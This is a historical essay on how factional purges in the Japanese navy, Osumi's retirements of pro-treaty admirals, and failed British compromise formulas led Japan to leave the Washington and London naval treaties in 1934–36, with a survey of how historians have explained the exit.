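The chief of the General Staff was Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, a naval officer and member of the imperial family who took the post in February 1932. His rank made it awkward for other officers to contradict him. During 1933 he and his vice-chief Takahashi Sankichi, an ally of Kato's, pressed the Ministry to rewrite the regulations that divided authority between the Ministry and the General Staff. Under the new rules, which took effect on 1 October, the General Staff drafted the navy's force requirements and took over much of the minister's peacetime authority over ships.

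Terashima Ken, who now ran the Naval Affairs Bureau, and his section chief Inoue Shigeyoshi opposed the change to the end. Fushimi suggested replacing Inoue to speed up the change. On 15 September Osumi moved Terashima to command the training squadron, then removed him from that post eighteen days later, officially because of illness.

The officers involved disagreed about who was responsible for Terashima's removal. Osumi's senior adjutant, Iwamura Seiichi, wrote in his diary that Terashima's attitude at a meeting had infuriated Fushimi and left Osumi with no choice. Kato wrote in his diary that Fushimi had not agreed to the removal but would not stop Osumi if he was determined. Kato had his own grudge, because he believed Terashima had planted a newspaper story about his retirement.

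In 1930 the cabinet and the Ministry settled the size of the fleet over the General Staff's objection. By 1934, keeping the ratio would have meant overruling Prince Fushimi, whose staff had the right to draft the figures. The Ministry still formally controlled appointments, but Vice-Minister Hasegawa Kiyoshi complained in May 1934 that the head of personnel was taking cases to Fushimi. General Staff officers were then discussing decisions that Hasegawa had not heard about.

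### The officers Osumi retired

Osumi returned as navy minister in January 1933, after a short first term. Over the next two years he retired six officers whose experience or views stood in the way of the General Staff. The last column of the table, based on Ota's career records, shows how much Ministry experience the navy lost with them.

| Officer | Role that made him a target | Left active service | Time in the Ministry |
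|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanashi Katsunoshin | Vice-minister during the 1930 dispute | March 1933 | 9½ years |
| Taniguchi Naomi | Succeeded Kato as chief of the General Staff in 1930 | September 1933 | Over 4 years |
| Sakonji Seizo | Chief naval adviser in London in 1930 | March 1934 | 6½ years |
| Terashima Ken | Opposed the 1933 reform | March 1934 | 5½ years |
| Hori Teikichi | Head of the Naval Affairs Bureau in 1930 | December 1934 | Nearly 6 years |
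| Banno Tsuneyoshi | Naval attaché in Washington, 1927–31, later head of publicity | December 1934 | Nearly 5 years |

A single retirement would not have looked unusual, since the promotion board of October 1934 alone decided to retire fifteen vice-admirals and thirteen rear-admirals. But Yamanashi was only 55 and had been a full admiral for about a year. Several of the six retired officers could have expected to become navy minister. Although the law allowed admirals on the reserve list to hold that office from 1913 to 1936, no cabinet appointed one. Four of the six ministers who followed Osumi up to 1944 had no Ministry service in the careers Ota lists.

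Banno lost his post for saying that the navy stayed out of politics. In 1934 the press reported that naval officers opposed General Ugaki Kazushige as a possible prime minister. Banno, who had just taken charge of publicity, told reporters that the navy had no position. A hard-line captain in his office stirred up the naval press corps against him. Hasegawa, Iwamura and the heads of the personnel and naval affairs bureaus advised Osumi to keep him, but Osumi dismissed him in June.

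Osumi had himself made his career in the Ministry. According to Ota, he moved towards Kato and Fushimi because Takarabe's fall had left him without a patron. Iwamura joked that Osumi had a disease that made him say yes to everyone. Arima Ryokitsu, a retired admiral, thought Osumi would always join the winning side to avoid responsibility. Kato could also bring in Togo Heihachiro, who had beaten the Russian fleet in 1905 and had once had Osumi as an aide. In 1932, while Kato was working to remove Yamanashi, Togo's confidant Ogasawara Naganari discussed the case with him, and Fushimi asked for Togo's opinion.

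### How Hori lost his career

Hori had graduated first in the naval academy's class of 1904, which also included his close friend Yamamoto Isoroku. Ota describes Hori as the direct heir to Kato Tomosaburo's ideas. He was likely to become navy minister, which would have given him control of promotions, so he could have brought the treaty's supporters back.

Hori's enemies attacked his record at Shanghai, where Japanese and Chinese forces fought early in 1932. Hori commanded a squadron there and was cautious about attacking the Chinese forts at Woosung. Other officers, several of them friendly with Kato, spread the story that he had lacked the will to fight. Suetsugu, who commanded a fleet nearby, resented Hori for refusing his repeated offers of reinforcements for a landing. Hori had thought the extra ships would get in the way.

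Watanabe suspects that Suetsugu or his circle organised the attacks. He thinks they chose Shanghai because Hori's side had followed the correct procedure over the London treaty and had the records to prove it.

Hori wrote a detailed defence in February 1933, but by then the story had spread through the navy. Eleven months later the head of personnel told him that his account might be true but that others did not see it that way. Meanwhile, Ishikawa Shingo, who later drafted the secret plan for leaving the Washington treaty, had told Kato that Hori and Kobayashi Seizo were plotting to remove Suetsugu.

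In November 1933 a promotion board made Hori a vice-admiral but left him without a real post. He spent the next thirteen months attached to the General Staff, which historians have usually taken as the first step in his retirement. Watanabe disagrees, because officers being retired normally left sooner, and Osumi had held the same position in 1924–25 before becoming vice-minister. He argues that Osumi was playing for time. Hori's classmates also tried to find him a post, and one of them, Shimada Shigetaro, seems to have been willing to give up his own as head of the General Staff's first department.

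Yamamoto appealed to Fushimi in September 1934, shortly before leaving for London, and Fushimi assured him that appointments would be fair. But the promotion board that met on 26 October had a different membership from the one that had spared Hori:

| Members of the promotion board | November 1933 | October 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet commanders | Kobayashi Seizo, Suetsugu, Imamura Shinjiro | Suetsugu, Takahashi Sankichi, Imamura Shinjiro |
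| Naval district commanders | Nomura Kichisaburo, Nakamura Ryozo, Sakonji | Nagano Osami, Fujita Hisanori, Yonai Mitsumasa |

Nomura had been Hori's commander at Shanghai and could contradict the rumours. By October 1934 Nomura and Kobayashi had moved to the Supreme War Council, and Osumi had retired Sakonji. Each removal made the next one easier. The new board retired Hori, along with Edahara Yurikazu, the top graduate of the class before Hori's, whom Kato liked. Watanabe thinks the two factions may have agreed to give up one star officer each.

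Osumi gave Hori the news on 30 October, at an annual duck hunt, and apologised for being unable to support him to the end. Hori thought this strange, since Osumi was the minister responsible. Osumi then got so drunk that Kato asked Fushimi to leave before anyone insulted him. Hori had once been Osumi's chief of staff, and Watanabe takes Osumi's behaviour as a sign of guilt.

Kobayashi Seizo told Harada that Fushimi was behind the campaign against Hori. But in March 1934 Koga told Iwamura that Kato wanted Hori out and that Fushimi did not want to go that far. Watanabe sides with Koga, partly because Fushimi told Yamamoto that he stayed out of retirement decisions. By then the earlier retirements had made Kato the senior admiral on active service, and so harder for Osumi to resist.

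On 9 December Yamamoto wrote to Hori that the navy's future looked chilling and that he doubted it could be saved. Hori left active service six days later, two weeks before Japan gave notice. His retirement cannot have caused the exit, because the government had decided to leave by early September and he had not held a policy post since 1931.

Yamanashi, Taniguchi, Sakonji and Terashima had all gone before that decision, so their absence could have affected it. Iwamura complained in his diary in September 1934 that the navy had driven out its best officers and had nobody left who could think ahead, and that even its dealings with the Foreign Ministry were going badly as a result.

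### A moderate prime minister

Kato and Suetsugu overreached in the summer of 1934. When the navy's senior admirals met in early June to discuss the coming naval talks, they took a hard line, while Kobayashi Seizo and Nomura argued for moderation. Iwamura noted that the moderates were the ones with practical experience of such work and that the hard-liners spoke in abstractions. Within days, officers outside the meeting knew who had said what. Hasegawa believed that Kato or Suetsugu had told a captain, who spread the story around the Sasebo naval base.

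Later that month Suetsugu, now commander of the Combined Fleet, the navy's main force, forwarded a petition in which his ships' captains demanded a hard line in the talks. Captain Nagumo Chuichi, who later led the carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor, had collected some of the signatures. The leak and the petition angered Fushimi, and Osumi told Harada that the prince had lost almost all confidence in Kato and Suetsugu.

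Kato also wanted to become prime minister when Saito's cabinet fell that July. His allies had first promoted Hiranuma, but the emperor's advisers objected that he led a nationalist society. The allies then put forward Kato, who reportedly planned to make Suetsugu navy minister. Osumi and Fushimi went along with this, at least nominally. On 4 July Saionji recommended Admiral Okada Keisuke instead. *Japanese Premier*, a press report from Japan, called the choice startling. It described Okada as a moderate who had made ratification of the London treaty possible by arranging a compromise between Hamaguchi's cabinet and the General Staff.

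Osumi stayed on as minister under Okada and began to discipline the hard-liners. He called the senior commanders to Tokyo to discuss arms limitation and discipline. In November he moved Suetsugu from the fleet to a shore command and sent Kobayashi Seizaburo, an admiral who had circulated his own paper on the naval talks, to a minor post in Korea. Ota therefore argues that Osumi and the navy's officials pushed out both factions in turn and left Fushimi as the only authority. He rejects the usual view that Osumi's purge gave Kato's group control of the navy.

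### The decision to give notice

Okada's government nevertheless adopted the hard-liners' main demand within two months. Kato's loss of favour did not save the ratio, because his quarrel with Fushimi was over leaks and petitions, and Osumi had been calling since May for Japan to free itself from the treaties. Okada was also in a weak position. The Seiyukai, which had a majority in the lower house, opposed his government, and Osumi could probably have brought it down by resigning if the navy had refused to supply another minister.

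Civilian groups also pressed for Japan to leave the treaty. The Imperial Bar Association of Japan urged the government to give notice of withdrawal in its *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* of 20 July 1934.

Resistance inside the government was limited. Kobayashi Seizo and Nomura had argued for moderation in private, but both kept their seats on the Supreme War Council, and by November Nomura was defending the navy's case in public. Hirota's diplomats tried only to keep Japan from being the sole country to leave, the finance minister fought over the budget, and Yamamoto could not change his instructions.

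The emperor's court had shown some unease about Kato in January 1934, when an imperial aide advised him to be more careful about what he said in public. Iwamura wondered whether the advice came from the emperor himself. But the court did not block the exit. In early December the emperor approved the draft notice and sent it to the Privy Council. The council, which Hamaguchi had needed to force to accept a limit on the fleet in 1930, approved the notice ending the Washington treaty on 19 December 1934. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* reported the next day that naval leaders joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons, bases and officers abroad, including Yamamoto. On 24 December Kato told Osumi that he meant to retire, and wrote in his diary of his joy at the end of the treaty.

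### Whether fear changed minds

Fear of murder could have produced the same result without leaving much evidence, because few politicians would admit to being afraid. The danger was real that autumn, and in November 1934 the military police arrested several young army officers, including Captain Muranaka Koji, on suspicion of planning a coup. The National Diet Library's *Army Factional Infighting* treats the affair as part of a struggle within the army.

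People told Harada things they would not say in public, so his record is a good place to look for signs of fear. Ota and Watanabe quote several of these conversations. Kobayashi Seizo blamed Osumi's weakness and his habit of doing whatever Fushimi asked, Saionji wanted to ease Fushimi out of office, and Osumi talked about which admirals Fushimi still trusted. None of them said that a threat to his life had changed his position on the treaties. The diaries of Iwamura and Kato likewise describe pressure from rank, rumour and ambition.

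The treaty's supporters in the navy did not act frightened. Kobayashi and Nomura argued for moderation two years after naval officers killed a prime minister, and Yamamoto took Hori's case to a prince. Osumi could retire such men or move them to less influential posts, so he did not have to scare them into changing their minds.

Japan's demands also did not rise straight after the murders. The government kept to the London treaty after the attack on Hamaguchi, and it did not decide to claim parity until two years after Inukai's death. By then the General Staff had gained new powers and the treaty's supporters had begun to leave. The violence mattered most because it ended party cabinets and because the trials that followed revived the case against the treaty. It may also have silenced politicians and editors who would otherwise have defended limitation, though some of those who fell silent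 had probably just stopped believing in it.

Many officers wanted to leave the treaties and did not need to be threatened. Nagumo and the other captains signed the petition. Osumi had wanted a higher ratio since at least 1927, before any of the murders. In October 1935, the navy seemed safe to Okada after it moved more hard-liners away from Tokyo, and he told Harada that its latest appointments had gone very well. Eleven weeks later, the navy's delegates walked out of the London conference.

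The attempted coup of 26 February 1936 cannot explain Japan's exit from the naval treaties, although some accounts of political violence in Japan link the two. It came six weeks after the walkout and nearly fourteen months after Japan gave notice. On the morning of the coup, army officers led their troops into central Tokyo, killed two former prime ministers and tried to kill Okada. The coup failed, and the army executed its leaders. Victoria contrasts the executions with the leniency towards Inoue Nissho.

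The coup weakened the fleet faction, which had links to the army radicals. In March the navy retired most of Kato's remaining allies, along with Kobayashi Seizo, apparently for balance. Yamamoto became vice-minister that December, and Yonai, who had called for discipline after the 1934 leak, became minister in February 1937. Neither man belonged to the fleet faction, but they did not bring Japan back to naval limitation.

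## Whether a better offer could have kept Japan in: ratios and the British debate of 1934

By the autumn of 1934 the treaty's opponents had the upper hand in the Japanese navy. A better offer from London and Washington might still have kept Japan in the treaty, or given moderates in Tokyo terms they could defend. In the twelve years since the Washington conference, neither government had offered to raise Japan's 60 percent ratio in battleships. The Americans ruled out any increase, but British ministers spent much of 1934 arguing about what Japan's goodwill was worth.

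In January Prime Minister MacDonald told Atherton, the American chargé in London, that Britain could never allow Japan an equal navy. But if Britain and the United States refused any change, he said, Japan would claim that the London treaty had ended and build freely, and he asked what would happen then.

### The Defence Requirements Committee

Until March 1932 British governments planned defence spending on the assumption that they would not have to fight a major war for ten years. Ministers dropped that assumption during the crisis in the Far East. In November 1933 they set up the Defence Requirements Committee to prepare a programme for "meeting our worst deficiencies", according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935). Its members were the heads of the three armed services, the senior officials of the Treasury and the Foreign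 Office, and the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey.

Hall reconstructs the argument from the committee's records. The service chiefs put the Far East first and Europe second. Sir Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office thought that Japan would attack only if Britain was already fighting elsewhere, so a strong deterrent in Europe would also protect Asia. Sir Warren Fisher of the Treasury wanted to concentrate on Germany and come to terms with Japan. He thought Britain would have to show Tokyo that it was independent of the United States, which he called "totally unreliable", and negotiate with Japan alone before the next naval conference. He also wanted Britain to tell Washington that the ratio system was finished and that each country could build what it liked.

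Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, objected that Japan would follow American building. If the United States had increased its capital ships from 525,000 tons to 700,000 and Japan had kept 60 percent of that, Japan would have had 420,000 tons, or 80 percent of Britain's allowance. Britain therefore needed a limit on the American fleet to keep its lead over Japan's.

Vansittart ended the deadlock by insisting that naval policy was outside the committee's remit. The committee's report, early in 1934, gave priority to European security and dealt only with existing deficiencies. The argument then moved to ministers, and Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, took up Fisher's case.

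In June Chamberlain proposed postponing the plan to send a battle fleet to the Far East in an emergency. He also wanted to cut the navy's five-year budget for new ships from £67 million to £55.5 million, or about £11 million a year. Finishing ships already under way would have cost £11.9 million in 1935–36 and £9.8 million in 1936–37, so the navy could have started almost nothing new for two years. Chamberlain argued that a British deterrent in the Far East would not be ready until 1938, and that if Britain also refused Japan's wishes at the naval conference, Japan would build more after 1936 and cancel out the deterrent by 1939.

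Most of his colleagues would not abandon the Far East, but they would not pay for the navy's programme either. In July the Admiralty withdrew its plans for a year, calculating that Japan would behave so badly in the coming talks that the navy would win the argument.

The Treasury's plan was poorly suited to keeping Japan in the treaties, because Fisher wanted to replace the ratios with a political understanding that would give Britain less reason to care how many ships Japan built.

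### What each side wanted from a pact

The British ambassador in Tokyo, Sir Robert Clive, reported Hirota's July suggestion of a non-aggression pact in a despatch that took a month to reach London. Chamberlain, by then acting prime minister, saw it on 13 August and asked Vansittart why Britain was not pursuing the idea. *Disarmament, Security and Defence Requirements* (Bell, 1996) describes Chamberlain using encouraging news from Tokyo, along with Germany's illegal rearmament, to press his strategy on the Cabinet.

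The head of the Foreign Office's Far Eastern department answered on 28 August with several objections. He thought a pact would offend the United States, China and the Soviet Union, and perhaps the Dutch. The Chinese might boycott British goods, and the Dominions would probably disapprove. Britain could not decently sign without a guarantee for China, which Japan was most unlikely to give. Japan might also take the offer as a sign of weakness, and its recent conduct suggested that it would keep a pact only as long as that suited Japan.

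Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's expert on naval limitation, was the only official who supported the idea. He hoped a pact would serve as "political camouflage" that let Japan accept naval limits in some form. Trotter's (1974) *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934* also lists checking the Japanese navy's demands among the purposes of the proposed pact.

On 25 September the Cabinet told Clive to ask Hirota what he had meant. Hirota was friendly but vague. Clive concluded that Hirota would be happy to see naval limitation end, and that he wanted an agreement with Britain only after the talks had failed, to soften the diplomatic consequences. Yoshida Shigeru, a Japanese diplomat who arrived in London in November as an ambassador at large, also disappointed the British.

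The pact therefore had three incompatible purposes. Craigie wanted it to save naval limitation, Chamberlain wanted it to make the size of Japan's fleet less important, and Hirota apparently wanted it to make leaving the treaties less costly. China was a further obstacle. Chamberlain and the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, agreed in October that any pact must protect China from further Japanese aggression, while Hirota would not accept a pact that restricted Japan's policy there. In late November the Foreign Office circulated advice from the Tokyo embassy that Japan had nothing to offer except vague concessions in industry and trade.

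Another British group wanted to side with the United States. Lord Lothian, a former junior minister, proposed that the two countries tell Japan they would build two ships for each of its own unless it accepted something like the existing ratio. He made the case for cooperation to Roosevelt in October and found him unreceptive. The Cabinet looked for a middle course.

### Formulas without a ratio

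Simon and Craigie devised the main British compromise. Simon borrowed the phrase "equality of status" from the disarmament talks with Germany. Craigie added a device he had tried in 1930–31, when France and Italy were quarrelling over whether their navies should be equal. Each government would announce its building programme for several years ahead as if it had decided on it alone. In fact the governments would negotiate the programmes beforehand, keeping them close to the existing ratio without stating any ratio in the treaty. The powers would also limit the size and guns of individual ships.

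Simon presented this to the Japanese on 7 November 1934. Clive meanwhile asked in Tokyo whether Japan would consider a non-aggression pact in return for a naval agreement that met Britain's requirements. On 19 November Ambassador Matsudaira replied that Japan could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". Two days later he added that Japan would discuss keeping the rules requiring notice of new ships, but would not sign any contract to maintain a smaller navy.

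The British had not explained their plan properly to the Americans, who learned some of it from the newspapers. On 12 November *The Times* published an interview in which Roosevelt warned Britain not to give up cooperation with the United States for the mirage of an agreement with Japan. The American delegate, Norman Davis, nevertheless advised Washington to go along with the attempt. He expected Japan to refuse, after which Britain would side with the United States. Secretary of State Hull feared that Japan might accept, and that people across the Far East would then think the old Anglo-Japanese alliance had returned.

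According to the U.S. State Department's record of a meeting on 23 November, Matsudaira had not said, in refusing, whether Japan might announce a non-binding programme. Four days after that meeting, a British ministerial committee, again led by Chamberlain, drew up a plan that became known as the "sloping line". Announcements would not be binding, and Japan could also gradually close the gap with Britain. The committee wanted no large increase before 1942, by which time it hoped Britain would be safer in Europe. After that, Japan could catch up much faster.

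Matsudaira and Rear-Admiral Yamamoto discussed the details until the end of December, but stressed that they had no instructions and could not commit their government. They would not set aside the principle of the common upper limit. Britain did not tell the Americans about the offer, but both the British and the Japanese knew that Washington would refuse any increase in Japan's ratio, even after 1942.

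| British formula | Tokyo's answer | Washington's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression pact tied to a naval agreement, autumn 1934 | Friendly but vague | Hull opposed any separate Anglo-Japanese agreement |
| Equal status, with negotiated programmes near the existing ratio, 7 November 1934 | Refused | Davis would let Britain try; Hull objected |
| Non-binding programmes that rose towards parity after 1942, from 30 November 1934 | Delegates discussed it without instructions | Britain did not ask |
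| Limits on the size and guns of ships, with no limit on total tonnage, 1934–36 | Refused | First rejected, then signed in March 1936 |

The idea of negotiated programmes survived the end of the talks. In December 1934 a report in Papers Past expected governments to go on examining a plan for voluntary announcements through ordinary diplomatic channels. Chamberlain told the Cabinet in January 1935 that Japan had become more cooperative once Britain stopped insisting on the ratio, but Hall argues that Japan had made no significant concession. In June 1935, six months before the naval conference, Britain weakened its case to Japan that ratios were out of date by signing an agreement that fixed the German fleet at 35 percent of the British one. Trotter thinks that an agreement with Germany based on building programmes would have left Britain in a stronger position at the conference.

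### Comparing the bargaining range in 1930 and 1934

Two governments have a bargaining range if the least that one will accept is no more than the most that the other will concede. The 1930 treaty shows that such a range existed that year, but it was very narrow and existed only because Japan's cabinet would accept less than its admirals wanted.

| | 1930 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Naval General Staff's minimum | 70 percent of American tonnage, overall and in heavy cruisers | An equal right to build |
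| Japanese government's minimum | 69.75 percent overall and 60 percent in heavy cruisers, with the last American cruisers delayed | An equal right to build |
| Most that Britain would concede | At least the terms Japan's government accepted | Equal status in words, roughly the existing ratio until 1942, then a rise towards parity |
| Most that the United States would concede | At least the terms Japan's government accepted | The existing ratio |

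In 1930 the General Staff's demand and the final American terms were only 1,290 tons apart overall, and 17,600 tons apart in heavy cruisers, less than the tonnage of two ships. In 1934 Japan wanted the same total tonnage as the United States, although the two treaties allowed it 423,150 tons less. No cabinet could make up a difference that size by delaying a few cruisers, and by then the cabinet had adopted the navy's demand.

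But Japanese officials had repeatedly said they did not want all those ships. The British and Japanese positions may have been close on how many ships Japan would build in the next few years. The two governments disagreed about whether Japan would be obliged to stop there. The sloping line removed that obligation, which makes it the most serious offer Japan received.

Britain could be flexible because Japan was not worried about the British navy. Captain Shimomura of the General Staff treated the balance with the United States as the only naval question that mattered to Japan, and called the British Empire "already an old man". Chatfield's colleagues believed that even the Japanese navy did not want parity with Britain, since Britain would never send its whole fleet to the Pacific. The United States could, and it also insisted on parity with Britain, so Japan could not claim equality with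 one and accept less from the other. Any real increase in Japan's ratio needed American consent, which Davis had ruled out in April regardless of Britain's position.

The American government had little reason to make concessions for an agreement. Hall reports that Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, thought the United States could view the cancellation of the conference "with equanimity". In September another State Department analysis concluded that if larger fleets were unavoidable, it would be better to end naval limitation and leave the United States free to build. It could outbuild Japan, and building warships now created jobs. The range of terms both countries might accept had therefore narrowed since 1930, as Japan asked for more and the Americans lost interest in a compromise.

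### An earlier offer of 70 percent

The case for a better offer is stronger for 1932 and 1933, when Japan was still demanding a better battleship ratio rather than parity. An increase to 70 percent would have given Japan 52,500 more tons of capital ships without reducing American tonnage. The treaty's supporters in the Japanese navy, several of whom were still on active service, could have presented this as the success Kato Kanji failed to achieve in 1921.

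Britain and the United States had reasons to refuse Japan a higher ratio. The planners calculated that raising it from 60 to 70 percent would have removed the American fleet's margin for an advance across the Pacific. It would also have rewarded Japan soon after the conquest of Manchuria. Besides, Japan had not yet asked officially. U.S. State Department summaries record that Matsudaira was still assuring Simon of this in June 1934. Waiting for a formal demand was normal diplomacy, but when Japan made one, it was for parity.

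A 70 percent ratio also probably would not have satisfied the treaty's opponents for long, since they had fought the 1930 terms, which came very close to it. But the offer might have helped the treaty's supporters enough to delay a break. By mid-1934, the purge of pro-treaty officers and the decline of party government had made the same offer much less likely to work.

### Whether the leaders tried hard enough

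In his essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman partly blames American and British leaders, who did not commit their prestige to the 1935 conference. His account of the earlier conferences supports this view. President Harding chose the American delegation himself in 1921 and wanted a proposal drastic enough to prove his sincerity. In 1927 President Coolidge sent a second-level delegation to Geneva, the British prime minister paid little attention, and the conference failed. In 1930 MacDonald led the British delegation, and the conference succeeded. In 1935 the new prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, stayed out of the talks, and Roosevelt's delegation was less senior than Hoover's had been.

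Four conferences are too few to establish a pattern, and politicians avoid negotiations that are likely to fail. Dingman himself writes that almost no one expected agreement by December 1935. The preliminary talks of 1934 are a better test because they took place before Japan gave notice. MacDonald and Simon met the delegations, Chamberlain worked on the British offers, and Roosevelt publicly appealed for a 20 percent cut in all the navies. This considerable attention from senior leaders produced no agreement. However, Roosevelt's proposal would have kept Japan at 60 percent, so his appeal committed his prestige to the ratio and made it harder to give up.

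In 1934 Japan had no leader who would overrule the General Staff. Hamaguchi had done so in 1930, after seeking an audience with the emperor, who told him to make "every effort" to reach a treaty quickly, but Okada did not try. According to *The Second London Naval Conference, 1930–1936* (2024), a chapter introducing documents from those years, it was no longer clear who spoke for Japan. Craigie thought his formula could work only if those who wanted a higher ratio for prestige were in charge in Tokyo, and nobody in London knew whether they were.

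Foreign leaders could still affect what moderates in Tokyo could argue. In 1930 Secretary of State Stimson had hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan, which helped Hamaguchi's case that refusal would isolate the country. In November 1934 Craigie argued for the opposite approach, avoiding any sign of a common front so that moderates could warn their opponents that going to extremes would create one. This was reasonable, but it let Japan reject each offer without seeing the consequences. Lothian's threat to build two ships to one would have made the consequences plain. But it would not have been very believable, because the Cabinet had just put off its naval programme and Congress had yet to pay for most of the fleet it had authorised in March.

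A private remark by Hirota is the best evidence that no offer would have prevented the notice of termination. Asked on 7 September 1934 about the conditions for ending the treaties, he answered, "We must terminate them, no matter how much the powers agree to our proposals." Trotter takes the remark from the record kept by Harada, Prince Saionji's secretary. Hirota had no obvious reason to exaggerate to Harada, and he was among the more conciliatory ministers. Six weeks later Matsudaira told Simon that Japan would consider denouncing the treaty only if the talks failed, according to Davis in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations*. Either Tokyo had not told its ambassador everything or he was trying to keep the talks alive.

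Hirota was speaking about the old treaties, so his statement did not rule out a new one. An offer of parity on paper, with non-binding building programmes and American support, might have brought Japan into a looser treaty after 1936. But Roosevelt and Hull were unwilling to consider such an offer, and it would have left Japan free to build up to the common limit whenever it chose. A lesser offer seems to have had much chance only before the autumn of 1933, and nobody made one then.

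## How Japanese and Western historians have explained the exit

Hirota said that Japan had to end the treaties whatever the other powers conceded, but his remark was not published until 1951, when that part of Harada's record came out in Japan. Until then, anyone explaining the exit had to rely on speeches, newspapers and diplomats' reports. As historians have gained access to more private papers, their explanations have shifted from Japanese militarism in general to quarrels among a few dozen officers.

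### Blame before the archives opened

Most Western commentators in 1936 blamed Japan's admirals, though few were alarmed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, the *Los Angeles Times* was cheerful about the walkout. A newspaper reader in London could hardly have known that the Japanese navy was divided, because foreigners heard mainly from the hard-liners. Osumi, Suetsugu and Nagano gave the speeches and interviews, while Iwamura complained about the purge only in his diary. The government had also told ministries to keep their disagreements out of the press.

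American naval officers also blamed the treaty. Ernest May writes in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that officers had objected from the start to a fleet whose size depended on money and domestic politics rather than likely threats. Their view gained support in the 1930s, when the powers resumed building warships and conflicts in Asia revived, and commentators began to cite the 1921–22 conference as an example of wishful thinking.

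The first serious history of that conference was *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940), by the American political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. According to May's summary, the Sprouts credited the conference with preventing an arms race and thought it showed the value of taking risks for peace, but they also thought it had encouraged illusions that the democracies were slow to give up. They concluded that future negotiators should settle the details, check that governments comply and rely as little as possible on goodwill.

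The Sprouts' narrative stopped in 1922, so it could show what the treaty had left undone but not why Japan ended it. Their advice about compliance also fits the exit poorly, because Japan gave notice openly, as Article XXIII allowed, and inspectors could not have prevented that.

The first large collections of documents appeared during the war. In 1943 the State Department published two volumes on relations with Japan, which filed the naval talks under Japan's "abandonment" of cooperation, and Japan's Board of Information published its own collection. Hatano Sumio (波多野澄雄) points out in *「外圧・反応国家論」を超えて*, a survey of research on Japanese diplomacy, that diplomatic history developed alongside nationalism, as countries used their own papers to defend their conduct. The American documents are still a main source for the 1934 talks. They record in detail what Davis and Hull thought of Japan's demands,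 but they include Japan's reasoning only as its diplomats chose to present it.

### The testimony of the survivors

Japan's armed forces burned most of their files at the surrender in 1945. The Allied tribunal in Tokyo then treated Japanese policy since 1928 as a conspiracy to wage aggressive war, which made leaving the treaties look like preparation for it. For years afterwards, Japanese academics avoided military history. According to Watanabe, this left former naval officers to write the first accounts of the treaty faction's fall. He quotes the historian Yoshida Yutaka, who thought the destruction of the records had given former staff officers a near monopoly on interpreting them.

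One of these officers, Takagi Sokichi, published a book on Yamamoto and Yonai in 1950. He blamed Osumi, whom he called a time-server, for inventing a grievance against Hori and robbing the navy of its best man. Sanematsu Yuzuru, another former officer, repeated the story in several books. But neither was close to the events. In 1934 Takagi was teaching at the naval staff college after an illness, and Sanematsu had not yet studied there. Both belonged to the circle of Yamamoto and Inoue Shigeyoshi, who admired Hori. Watanabe thinks they were probably repeating what they had heard later, and that it is dangerous to treat their version as fact.

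Most of the men they accused were dead and could not give their side. Kato Kanji had died in 1939, Osumi in 1941 and Suetsugu in 1944. The treaty's supporters survived, and it now counted in their favour that Osumi had forced them out before the war. In January 1946, at a meeting of former naval leaders, Toyoda Teijiro recalled that the Ministry had given Nomura command at Shanghai in 1932 because Suetsugu might have widened the fighting. That July, Hori lectured on the London treaty to a government commission investigating the causes of the war. He, Yamanashi, Sakonji and Kobayashi Seizo later advised a group under Nomura that was planning a new navy.

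The biographies changed in the same way. Three of the works on Kato that Watanabe lists are biographies published between 1941 and 1944, when the navy was at war with the United States, the country Kato had wanted to prepare against. The six he lists on Yamanashi all date from 1968 or later.

Shimada Shigetaro's testimony is harder to interpret. Shimada was navy minister when war with America began, and in 1967 he told Japan's official war historians that someone like Hori would have handled affairs better in that post. Watanabe takes the remark as regret, because Shimada had tried to save Hori in 1934 and probably felt he could have done more. But Shimada was also attributing the disaster of 1941 to a personnel decision that other men had made seven years earlier.

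Diaries written at the time confirm much of what the survivors said, including Osumi's weakness and Kato's pressure on him. But the survivors understate how many officers wanted to leave. They attribute the exit to a few ambitious men, although the hard line had support well beyond Kato's circle.

### Histories based on archives

A group of mainly diplomatic historians founded the Japan Association of International Relations in December 1956, according to Inoue Masaya's (井上正也) review of the field, *日本の国際政治学における日本外交（史）*. In 1962 and 1963 the association's researchers published *The Road to the Pacific War* (太平洋戦争への道), seven volumes of narrative and one of documents. They had access to surviving ministry files, private papers and former officers. The documents volume contains the message from Washington in which Kato Tomosaburo discussed abolishing the General Staff. Ota uses this message as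 evidence of Kato's views.

Kobayashi Tatsuo, who wrote the part on naval limitation, saw the 1930 dispute over supreme command as the decisive event, which gave the General Staff and the nationalist right a grievance they could use for years. Much of the surviving evidence on that dispute comes from the treaty's supporters, including the file that Koga smuggled out for Hori, so their case is easier to document. An English translation of Kobayashi's account of the 1930 treaty appeared in 1984 and strengthened the impression that the outcome in 1934 followed from the quarrel of 1930.

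The American historian James Crowley rejected the idea of a conspiracy. In *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966), he used the Tokyo tribunal's files and Japanese government records, many of which the American occupation had microfilmed. He concluded that responsible ministers and staff officers had made Japan's policy in pursuit of security and independence, and that fanatics had not forced it on them. This was a useful correction, but such files are biased too. A cabinet paper records what ministries finally agreed, so it makes policy look more deliberate and united than it may have been. It would rarely mention either the rumours about Hori or Suetsugu's habit of reopening settled questions.

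Crowley also had no access to British government records, which were closed for fifty years until a change in the law cut the period to thirty at the start of 1968. That opened the files for 1934, which Trotter, Pelz and Hall used. Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) combined British, American and Japanese records and remains the fullest account in English of the failed conference. But by tracing a race from London to Pearl Harbor, it makes the exit look like the first stage of a war that Japan's navy was not yet planning to fight. The British files can also mislead, because they contain so many draft offers that the choice among them seems more important than it probably was in Tokyo.

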